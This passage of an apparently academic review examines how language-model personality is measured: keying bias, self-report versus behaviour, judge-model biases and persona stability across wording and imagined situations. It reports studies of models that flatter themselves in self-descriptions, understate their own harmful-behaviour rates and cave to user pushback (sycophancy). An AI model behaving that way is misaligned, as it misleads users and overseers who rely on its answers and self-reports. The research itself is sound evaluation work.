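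The proprietary models' biases were also smaller. Their typical size matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double it for openness and extraversion. The researchers say both groups of models look clearly more biased when compared with the average human respondent, because averaging removes noise from the human figures. But averaging also lets people who lean high cancel out people who lean low, so comparing the models with individual people seems fairer. By that standard, the proprietary models are closer to people than they appear from the headline figures. Model size made little difference among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

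The bias shares also concern only differences between models. If every assistant had a true agreeableness of 4.2 and they differed only in bias, the correlation between forward and reverse means would be +1 and the bias share would be 100 per cent, even though every assistant's answers described it as agreeable. A trait that all models share adds nothing to the variance between them, so this analysis can't detect it or rule it out.

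Trait estimates can give some evidence of whether models share a common trait level. Meyer and colleagues' models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which counts against a strong common character in that panel. However, most of the panel consists of open models, including five that scored exactly 3, the midpoint, because they gave constant answers. Other studies find a common tendency. In Serapio-García and colleagues' data, the post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than the base versions on the four traits people like to have and lower on neuroticism. All three of Peereboom and colleagues' GPT models scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

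*Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared 244 models from 49 families, a much larger sample. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, and four of the Big Five were practically indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. Instruction-tuned versions again gave more socially desirable answers than base versions. The researchers conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. That seems right for comparisons between models, but we would also expect a figure of roughly 3 per cent if post-training had taught most models to describe themselves in the same pleasant way.

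The bias finding is compatible with Serapio-García and colleagues' results. They used the same 300 items, and 40 to 60 per cent of the items on each scale are reverse-keyed. As the ten-item example shows, response bias can't produce an alpha of .97 on such a scale, so the biographies they used must have changed the content of the answers. A capable model can give coherent answers as fifty different characters, while the default personas of 56 models differ mostly in how they use the response scale.

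Models may also differ reliably in ways that the Big Five miss. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how pleasant, arousing or moral they are, five times each. Their analysis separated what all the models agreed on, each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for associations with gender. A model's distinctive ratings on one quality also predicted its distinctive ratings on another better than other models' did.

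This corresponds to the model-by-context variance of a generalizability study, and it shows that stable differences between models can remain after a simple bias is removed. Some of this variance may still come from how models use the scale, because the analysis removes only a uniform shift. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models would rate pleasant words too high and unpleasant ones too low, which would look like a reaction to particular words. Rating the word "funeral" is also different from being warm to a bereaved user, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences in ratings predict behaviour.

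### What a balanced instrument requires

Meyer and colleagues recommend instruments in which the trait and the bias affect answers in opposite directions on half of the items. Each scale needs this balance separately, since a questionnaire that is balanced overall could still measure warmth with only forward-keyed items. Behavioural tasks need balancing too. If a model chooses between a safe and a risky lottery, the risky one should be option A half of the time and option B the other half, so that a preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a preference for risk. Testers should also publish the mean scores for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items so that readers can calculate the bias themselves.

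Meyer and colleagues found in their prompting conditions that reversing the answer scale for every item is not enough. They suggest reversing it for half of the items, which would avoid having to write good opposites, but they haven't tested this.

Balancing a scale with oppositely worded items doesn't help if the items don't apply to the model. An assistant might sensibly reject both "I like to go to parties" and "I avoid parties", and the equation would count this as a bias towards low answers. Such items may explain part of the bias on the personality scales, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the models' biases were larger on the risk instruments, which include lottery choices that a model can make as well as a person can. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original items of human questionnaires did not describe language models adequately, but that adapted versions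 could.

A balanced scale also doesn't correct for flattering answers. A model that agrees that it is kind and disagrees that it is cruel gets a high agreeableness score from both items, whether or not its replies to users are kind. The Stanford HAI article *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* reports that Johannes Eichstaedt, Aadesh Salecha and others found this tendency in every model they surveyed. A model's answers changed once it had seen a handful of questions and could identify them as a personality test. Asking each item in a fresh chat, as Meyer and colleagues did, should weaken this effect, although a model may recognise even a single item from a famous questionnaire.

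A related difficulty, according to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), is that models may have seen these inventories in training and may reproduce the profiles that the scientific literature suggests. A model that has learned how an item is scored can also answer the reversed version consistently, so it would pass the test of forward and reverse means. Newly written items would reduce this risk, but they would lack the decades of human data that made the old ones attractive.

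## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

A balanced questionnaire with newly written items would deal with response bias and memorised wording, but its scores would still describe only how a model fills in questionnaires. Assistants rarely do this in ordinary use, so a tester who wants to use the scores to predict behaviour in other contexts has to show that the answers correlate with behaviour there.

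People's self-descriptions do predict their behaviour, as questionnaire scores correlate at about .5 with average states in daily life. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar link in eight open models. Each model rated itself on two Big Five questionnaires. The researchers then took real user queries with prewritten replies, which human raters had linked to particular traits, and calculated how probable each model found each reply. The two questionnaires ranked a model's five traits similarly (average correlation .77), but their rankings correlated only weakly with the ranking implied by the reply probabilities (averages of .26 and .11). People who filled in the shorter questionnaire did tend to identify with the replies that matched their profiles, so the replies can reflect what the questionnaires measure.

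Part of the explanation may be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they are testing. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide this, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent.

Self-reports could predict behaviour in several senses. A model might act more cautiously under the settings in which it describes itself as more cautious. Models that describe themselves as more cautious than other models might also act more cautiously than those models. Or a model might correctly report which situations make it cautious. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, someone can know that they are shyer than their friends without being able to say which parties they will leave early.

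Measurement error also limits how high any of these correlations can be. If the self-report has reliability r_xx and the measure of behaviour has reliability r_yy, the highest correlation to expect is

r_max = √(r_xx × r_yy)

With reliabilities of .95 and .31, for example, even a perfect link would show up as a correlation of about .54.

### Self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, first examined how post-training changes self-reports. They gave six base models and their post-trained versions questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The post-trained models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their scores also varied less on every scale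 except agreeableness, according to Levene's test, which compares how far scores lie from the median of their group. Variability fell by about 40 per cent for the Big Five and 45 per cent for self-regulation. Because the test compared one group of six models with another, some of the drop may be due to the models becoming more alike rather than each becoming steadier.

The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Others measured stereotyped word associations, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed. The researchers used studies of people to determine the expected direction of the association between each trait and task. About 24 per cent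 of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the expected direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

If the significance threshold was the usual 5 per cent, 24 per cent of associations being significant is more than chance should produce. The self-reports may therefore be related to behaviour, but a tester could not have predicted the direction of the relationship. Only the largest Qwen model clearly beat chance, with 82 per cent of its associations in the expected direction. Among 12 models, one such result would occur by luck about a quarter of the time.

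The 27 conditions differed only in system prompt, temperature and chance, so each model's self-reports may have varied too little to predict anything. A stronger manipulation, prompting the models to be agreeable, greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but still had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

Self-descriptions may also fail to predict behaviour because the Big Five describe people, not chat models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids this problem by using items about things that chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered 300 items 30 times each, with every item in a fresh conversation. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 agree-or-disagree items and kept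 the 100 items that loaded clearly on one of five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, but Contreras chose five by judging which solution fitted, replicated and made most sense.

The questionnaire is highly reliable by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha ran from .930 to .974, and the models' scores on the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with their scores on the last 15. But the models did not change between runs, so the correlation mostly shows that averaging 15 answers removes the sampling noise.

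To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five characteristics. Across the 25 models, self-reports and human ratings correlated at .09 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but with so few models its interval ran from −.18 to .70.

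The result for guardedness is the strongest evidence against self-descriptions predicting behaviour. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly .8 with the models' self-descriptions, but the actual correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

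The rating format may be part of the problem. The other 60 items described a situation and asked the model to choose among four responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-or-disagree items about the same tendencies. If two kinds of self-report disagree this much, at least one of them must predict behaviour poorly.

Models also seem to know little about which situations affect them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each exam subject, and asked it to predict those rates. Across all the evaluations, predictions correlated with behaviour at .04, or .24 when the model saw the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general", made with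 the same questions shown, correlated with the model's behaviour just as well, at .28, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge of AI assistants. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

There is some evidence that models have a narrower kind of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts were more accurate than other models trained to predict the same answers. Some researchers attribute this to each model just being most similar to itself. Either way, a model can work out its answer to one prompt by processing that prompt, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single calculation contains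 the rate of a behaviour across many contexts.

### Asking about the act itself

Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above .20 with one specific act. The theory of planned behaviour, from social psychology, predicts an act from a person's intention to perform it in that situation, and in people the two correlate at about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious, as a Big Five item might.

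Each questionnaire concerned one of two opposite policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. The models then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same settings, and nobody told them to be consistent. The table shows how their behaviour correlated with their intention or, for honesty, with their attitude to the policy.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
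|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 |

Pooled over the first three tasks, the correlation between the model's answers to specific questions and its behaviour in the same conversation was .40, within the human range. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on those tasks, although the model could still see its answers. Having the self-report and the task in one conversation was therefore not enough to predict behaviour well without specific questions.

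Specific questions also did not reliably predict behaviour when they were asked in a separate conversation, except for honesty. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-description and behaviour across conversations. The correlation for the large Qwen model that had stood out in *The Personality Illusion* fell from .72 to −.14.

How the researchers scored behaviour affects what these figures mean. They reversed the sign of the outcome for one of the two policies, so that a high score always meant following the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model consistently defers on 80 per cent of dilemmas, and rates its intention to judge independently at 5 and its intention to defer at 2. Its behaviour then matches the policy it rates higher only 20 per cent of the time and the other policy 80 per cent of the time. The correlation is strongly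 negative, although neither the ratings nor the behaviour changed. Such a correlation partly shows whether a model follows the policy it rates higher, but is much weaker evidence of whether a small change in its self-report goes with a change in behaviour.

This helps explain the negative figures for stereotyping. Models endorsed unbiased categorisation but produced stereotyped associations in both kinds of session, almost regardless of the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, but a fixed mismatch between what the models endorse and what they do would be enough to explain the figures.

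The studies conflict less than their correlations suggest. When the questionnaire and the behaviour came from separate conversations, broad traits failed to predict behaviour in both studies that used them, and Contreras's purpose-built items did little better. Specific intentions predicted behaviour across several tasks only when they were still in the context. The one real disagreement is over whether self-reports could still help in choosing between models. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest they could, because differences between models in self-report correlate with differences in behaviour. Contreras tested more than twice as many models and found little sign of this correlation, so it would be unwise to choose a model by its self-report.

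### A shared state or the model's own earlier words

A model's questionnaire answers might agree with its later behaviour in the same conversation for two reasons. Something in the model, or in the instructions it starts with, might shape both. The questionnaire and the answers might also change the behaviour themselves, because they are now part of the context.

For sycophancy, the second explanation fits much better. Several models almost never changed their answers under social pressure after the questionnaire, but changed 75 to 100 per cent of them without it. Their self-reports were fairly similar in the two kinds of session, with a correlation of .59, so their behaviour changed much more than their self-descriptions. A developer who ran the questionnaire and the test in one conversation would wrongly conclude that these models resist social pressure in ordinary use, where there is no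 questionnaire.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, provides direct evidence that models respond to their own earlier text. He gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the first answer into the model's turn himself and measured the effect on the second:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no"

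The two conversations differed in only one token, which the model had not chosen, so a prior disposition could not explain the difference. Some pairs moved in opposite directions rather than towards the same answer, which makes sense because calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice and let it answer again. The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 per cent when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

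Neither experiment used self-descriptions, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how much of the .40 it explains. Testers could find out by planting questionnaire answers that the model did not give. If a model that normally declares its independence defers more after a planted statement that it intends to defer, the text itself is affecting its behaviour. If it behaves as it does after its own answers, it is more likely that a shared state produces both the answers and the behaviour.

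Honesty is the best candidate for a shared state, since most of its correlation remained in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues treat that result as provisional because they could not run their usual check and the two honesty policies were not true opposites.

### Scoring behaviour without asking the model

If self-reports cannot replace measurements of behaviour, testers have to score the behaviour itself, and every scoring method has its own errors. Judge models can rate thousands of replies cheaply. In Contreras's study, three judges rated all 2,500 replies, except that no judge scored models from its own developer. Their averages per model correlated with human ratings at .51. However, their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people. The judges were rating little more than length, while people also seem to have considered whether the extra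 words were wanted.

Judges can also make errors similar to those in self-reports. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. This difference was barely significant in a single test, so it may not replicate, but a researcher who validated the questionnaire only against judges would have thought the responsiveness scale worked.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes other judge biases, including a preference for answers in a certain position and different treatment of replies that carry a well-known model's name. Having the judge rate one reply at a time eliminates position bias, and removing the names prevents the name bias, but neither step removes a preference for longer replies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

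Human ratings are a useful but noisy check. Contreras's raters agreed only modestly on individual replies, with intraclass correlations from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness. Averages over many replies were more reliable, so a tester can use them to compare models with some confidence, but a single low score is weak evidence.

Counting words or phrases requires no rater, and anyone can reproduce the result. But a phrase may not mean what the tester assumed. Contreras counted typical refusal phrases as a sign of guardedness and found that people rated the models that used more of them as *less* guarded.

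Word counts can also miss how the situation changes an agent's tone. Han, Kwon and Gratch counted positive emotion words in their four settings. Agents prompted to be agreeable scored 10.3 in both friendly small talk and the refund dispute, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 in both. But a language model used to rate emotional tone rated the small talk as positive and the disputes as negative.

Tasks measure an observable choice instead of relying on opinions about a reply. In the refund dispute, for example, the agent's concession is the number of percentage points it gives up from a full refund. But choices depend on ability as well as character. A model may turn over too many cards because it miscalculates the odds, not because it is risk-seeking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* addresses a similar problem in games of several rounds.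 Its 2026 analysis compares predicted and observed choices only in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for.

Tasks also need a baseline for chance. The experiment with hidden answers shows that some of the answers that change after a user disagrees would have changed anyway, so a raw count of changed answers overstates sycophancy. A task may also fail to separate the models, which leaves no differences for a questionnaire to predict. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made decisions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values expressed in their decisions correlated at .99 or higher for every pair of models.

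Song and colleagues measured how probable a model finds prewritten replies. This method needs no judge and has no sampling noise, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only the prewritten replies. When the researchers ranked five prewritten replies to each query alongside ten that the model had generated, the most probable prewritten reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. The prewritten replies were therefore plausible for these models, but the method would miss a rare cold or bizarre reply unless someone had thought to include it.

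## How persona scores vary with wording and situation

An assistant's persona score usually changes with the wording of the test and the situation in which it takes place, whether the tester uses a questionnaire or scores replies. Swapping the order of two questionnaire items, or replacing "talkative" with "chatty", hardly affects what the questions mean, so a different score suggests measurement error. A user who mentions that her father died last week changes the situation. If the assistant answers her more gently than it answers other people, it may have the same character but be in a different state.

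A change of language is harder to classify as a change in wording or in situation. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o's personality scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, varied with the language. A faithful translation rewords the question, but its language also gives the model information about who is asking, and manners that seem polite in one country may seem cold in another.

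### Reordering and rewording a questionnaire

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million answers to measure how much such harmless changes matter. Their framework, PERSIST, uses the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with answers from 1 to 5. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders. For a separate test, one of the tested models wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. The temperature was 0 in every test except the one on reasoning, so random token sampling should explain little of the spread.

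The abstract mentions 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29 models. The tests of size, paraphrase and conversation history used 23. The other six (two DeepSeek, two GPT-OSS and two Claude models) were used only in the reasoning test. The abstract's 25 is probably the 23 plus the two DeepSeek models. The abstract that Tosato and colleagues published in the conference proceedings in March 2026 still gives 25.

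The most quoted result is that even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Only one model in the main tests, Llama 3.1 405B, was that large. A standard deviation of 0.3 on one item is also fairly small. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3.

Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden and dangerous shifts in behaviour. On an item with a standard deviation of 0.3, three standard deviations come to 0.9 points, less than the distance to the next answer option. But an average standard deviation of 0.3 doesn't rule out larger shifts on some items, because the average would be the same if a fifth of the items had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the rest never moved.

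A trait score is the mean of several items, and averaging removes much of this spread. If each of k items has a standard deviation of s from one order to the next, and the items' deviations correlate at r on average, then

SD of the trait score = s × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

If ten independent items each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the trait score has a standard deviation of about 0.09. This average can therefore be fairly stable even when answers to single items are not. But the items may not be independent, because they share a conversation and an early answer could push several later ones in the same direction. With a correlation of .3 between items, the standard deviation of the trait score doubles to 0.18, and with a correlation of 1, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Balanced keying gives some protection, because it cancels the effect of any order that makes the model choose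 higher numbers throughout.

Item order matters only because the model can see its earlier answers. PERSIST asked for one rating at a time within a single conversation, so each new order gave the model a different history. The resulting spread in scores is probably another case of a model responding to its own earlier words. A tester who only wants a questionnaire score can easily avoid it by asking each item in a new chat, which would make all 250 orders the same test.

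### Stable totals and unstable patterns

Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, compared average scores with the pattern of correlations among the answers. GPT-4o completed the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire while playing American and Chinese-American respondents, and Yuan varied the order of the questions. Randomising the order reduced the performance of the average Big Five scores by 21 per cent. The performance of the correlation patterns fell by 42 per cent when respondents had different orders, but recovered to 84 per cent when they all had the same order, compared with 76 per cent for the averages. These figures presumably refer to how well each measure tells the two personas apart, in which case guessing would score about 50 per cent.

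The recovery suggests that item order affects the answers in a fairly regular way, since random disturbance would not disappear when all respondents get the items in the same order. Item order also matters for factor analysis, which uses correlations among items. Mixing orders could obscure a pattern that a shared order would reveal, but a pattern that appears under only one order is poor evidence of a trait.

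Totals can hide unstable answers outside personality tests too. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) assigned 41 personas, such as a biologist or a young person, to five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to medicine. The researchers tested 48 settings, combining four ways of phrasing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. They measured accuracy, not personality, so their results concern how an assigned persona affects a model's answers in general.

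The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, averaged 73.7 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Yet a persona gave a wrong answer in at least one setting to about 53 per cent of the questions it ever got right. That measure is very strict, because a persona with a 98 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in each setting has only a 38 per cent chance of answering it correctly in all 48 (0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38). So the 53 per cent doesn't mean that the model loses half of its knowledge when the setting changes.

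Guerra-Solano and Li found that the wording of the question contributed more instability than the temperature did. Asking the model to explain its answer was particularly disruptive. The choice of persona had little effect on stability, but the best and worst personas changed between a plain prompt at temperature 0 and a wordier one at temperature 1. If the real differences between personas are small, even slight changes in accuracy will change the ranking. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with several wordings before claiming that a lawyer persona answers legal questions best.

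### What made the answers more or less steady

In PERSIST, larger models gave steadier answers to individual items. They also gave more extreme descriptions of themselves, scoring higher on desirable traits and lower on the others. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement in steadiness may occur because answers near the ends of the scale have less room to vary.

Paraphrasing increased the spread more than reordering did in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models may be more sensitive to small differences in meaning. For example, "speaks a lot" means nearly the same as "is talkative" but could sound more like a complaint. Part of the spread may therefore be a reasonable response to slightly different questions.

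Conversation history made the smaller models much less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. The p-value for the larger models is below .001, but a signed-rank test on four models can't give a two-sided value below .125, so the researchers must have counted individual items as separate cases. The result is therefore good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general. The larger models' greater consistency also may not come from a firmer character, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them.

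Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the spread of a model's answers. It also tended to lower the perplexity, which here is one divided by the probability the model gave to its answer. Tosato and colleagues call this paradoxical, but the two results are compatible. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning end in a confident 4 and the other half in a confident 2. The perplexity is 1, the lowest possible value, while the standard deviation is a full point. At the temperature of 0.6 used in this test, a model without reasoning samples little more than a digit, whereas a reasoning model first samples a long argument, and any token in it can lead to a different conclusion.

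Assigning a Buddhist monk persona made the answers steadier, and assigning a persona with schizophrenia made them more variable. The abstract reports greater variability for "misaligned personas", but the main text gives a significant increase only for schizophrenia, and "misaligned" is a poor word for a diagnosis. The researchers based the schizophrenia persona on diagnostic criteria, which include disorganised thinking, so a model that answered erratically may have been following its instructions.

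Tosato and colleagues also rewrote items that don't suit a chat model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Scores varied about as much on the new items as on the old ones, so questions about human life are unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. However, the rewritten scales have not been separately validated.

### The claim about architecture

Tosato and colleagues conclude from these results that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, as distinct from the weights it learns in training. PERSIST can't identify the architecture as the cause, because it compares finished models that differ in size, training data and post-training all at once. Testing the claim would require training networks with different architectures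 on the same data and comparing their stability.

The monk persona reduced the spread without any change to the network, which suggests that the spread doesn't depend only on the network. Tosato and colleagues also suggest that training data makes models inconsistent, because they learned from many kinds of internet text and can simulate many personalities.

Some evidence suggests that training can hold a behaviour steady. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models under seven persona conditions, with instructions such as "be creative". They found that the conditions had no effect on sycophancy in Claude Sonnet, the more strongly aligned of the two. If post-training produced that result, the architecture allows a behaviour to be held steady. But the two models differ in more than their post-training, and the test may have been too mild to provoke any sycophancy.

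PERSIST also measures only self-descriptions, which predict behaviour poorly. Some of the instability may come from the questionnaire format. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates traits from a model's activations and reports that these estimates vary less than questionnaire scores when the items or the assigned role change. This suggests that not all of the variation comes from the persona, although a steadier measure isn't necessarily more accurate.

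### Telling a model that it is getting divorced

*PTCBENCH* varies the situation the model is supposed to be in rather than the questions. Its 39,240 trait records come from four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that run a model with their own instructions and procedures. Each system was tested with the NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, first in a neutral setting and then under 12 conditions. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as childbirth, divorce or losing a job.

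The prompt told the model that it was in the place or going through the event, and instructed it, "Immerse yourself fully in this situation". It also said that the circumstances might influence the model's reactions. The prompt included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which a model could take as a standard to stick to or as a hint that the tester expected something new.

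With 12 items per trait, scores run from 12 to 60, and a 10-point shift means the average answer moved by 0.83. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose by up to 10 points in some traits when prompted to imagine being on a campus or in a vehicle. Under the divorce prompt, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. The agent framework AutoGen, running GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several imagined places, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2. This difference is another reason to count the surrounding software as part of the unit being measured.

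These shifts measure something different from the average effects of the six places in the benchmark's coefficient tables, which range from only 0.016 to 0.082. The 10 points are a raw difference between two total scores. Each average effect is the mean of the absolute regression coefficients for the five traits, and one version of the regression also adjusts for the earlier score. If the regression used average item scores, a shift of 10 points would become 0.83.

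That explanation accounts for only part of the discrepancy. Gemini's coefficients for extraversion lie between −0.17 and −0.04, so they are much smaller than 0.83 and have the opposite sign to the increases in the text. All the models' coefficients for places are also smaller than their standard errors, so none is distinguishable from zero. The raw shifts are probably the better guide to how the answers changed, but the conflict makes both sets of figures less trustworthy.

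Other entries raise more serious doubts. In the detailed table of life events, the effect of each of the six events on Claude Sonnet 4's extraversion is 1.5 times the effect on humans, and the effect on its openness is 1.3 times the human effect, apart from rounding. GPT-OSS-120b's effects are also fixed multiples of the human ones. In the table of places, all 30 of GPT-OSS's standard errors are identical to Gemini's. Separate measurements would almost never produce such regularities. The table of life events also shows a tiny decrease in Claude's neuroticism after divorce, while the text reports an increase of more than 14 points. Until someone explains these numbers, the standardised results for Claude and GPT-OSS are not usable evidence about either model.

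The comparison with people is also weak because it appears to use two different kinds of standard deviation. *PTCBENCH* concludes from changes divided by a standard deviation that models often react to life events at least ten times as strongly as people do. For people, that standard deviation is normally the spread between individuals, but for a model in its default state it appears to be the spread between repeated runs, which is tiny at the benchmark's temperature of 0.2. A 10-point drop would be 20 standard deviations if the spread between runs were 0.5 points, but only 1.4 if the spread between people were 7 points. The human figures also describe lasting personality change after an event, whereas the model's answers describe a reaction in the middle of one.

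The benchmark found that models have a stable baseline partly because its rules removed the least stable results. It ran each assessment three times and automatically repeated any set of runs whose reliability was 0.8 or lower. This may be a sensible way to get a clean score, but it biases a measurement of stability.

Some of the results about assigned personalities may come from the limits of the scale. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be highly neurotic, it scored 55 out of 60, and the divorce prompt then lowered the score by 2.7 points. When they told it to be low in neuroticism, it scored 13.5, and the same prompt raised the score by 6.2. *PTCBENCH* suggests that strong presets restrain change, but a score of 55 has little room to rise, and a score of 13.5 has almost no room to fall.

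The benchmark shows that these models can play a person in trouble. A model that reports more anxiety when told to imagine its own divorce has followed the instruction well. Its answers don't show how it would treat a user who is getting divorced, which is the situation most assistants will face.

### Changing the conversation itself

Han and colleagues put agents with the same personality prompts into four kinds of conversation, which is closer to ordinary use. In two of them, a refund dispute and a joint decision about artworks, they also recorded whether the agent reached agreement with a partner that had no assigned personality. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in agreement.

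| Trait in the prompt | Dispute, high | Dispute, low | Artworks, high | Artworks, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Extraversion | 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Agreeableness | 20 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

On average, agents agreed in 7 per cent of the disputes and 65 per cent of the artwork decisions, so the task mattered far more than the personality. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both tasks. Whole Trait Theory would predict this pattern, in which the overall level shifts between situations but the difference between individuals persists. However, the percentage in every cell is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten conversations per cell. The advantage of agreeable agents would then be only two conversations in each task, a difference that chance could easily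 produce.

The differences are clearer in how much the agents conceded. In the dispute, agreeable agents had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the last turns, while disagreeable and neurotic ones stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation. In the artwork task, Han and colleagues added up how many places each of five artworks had moved from the agent's original ranking. The partner began with the opposite ranking, so an agent that accepted it completely would score 12 (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4). Agreeable and open agents reached 6 or 7, about halfway, and their opposites stayed below 3. An instruction to be agreeable therefore affected decisions as well as tone in two quite different tasks.

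The type of task may also affect how consistently a model keeps to its assigned personality. Earlier research that Han and colleagues review found more consistency in structured tasks than in open-ended conversation. This may be because structured tasks leave fewer ways to respond. A multiple-choice question, for example, limits the model to the listed answers. A tester who compares consistency across tasks would need to allow for this difference.

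### Inconsistency or adaptation

Tosato and colleagues say that models, unlike people, lack consistent behaviour resembling a personality. Han and colleagues interpret the changes they found as coherent adjustments to the situation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) similarly describes personality in language models as fluid and responsive to the situation.

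Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups changed different things. PERSIST held the situation fixed and altered the order and phrasing of the questions, while Han and colleagues altered the situation and used a single description for each level of a trait. The same model could easily shift its answers by a few tenths of a point when the question order changes and also become firmer whenever a conversation turns into a dispute. Neither study compares the size of the two effects in the same model.

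To separate them, a tester first has to check that a shift between situations repeats when the wording changes. Suppose an assistant's warmth averages 3.6 in small talk and 2.9 in disputes, a difference of 0.7, and the tester has written n versions of each. If the averages for individual versions have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference is

√(s²/n + s²/n)

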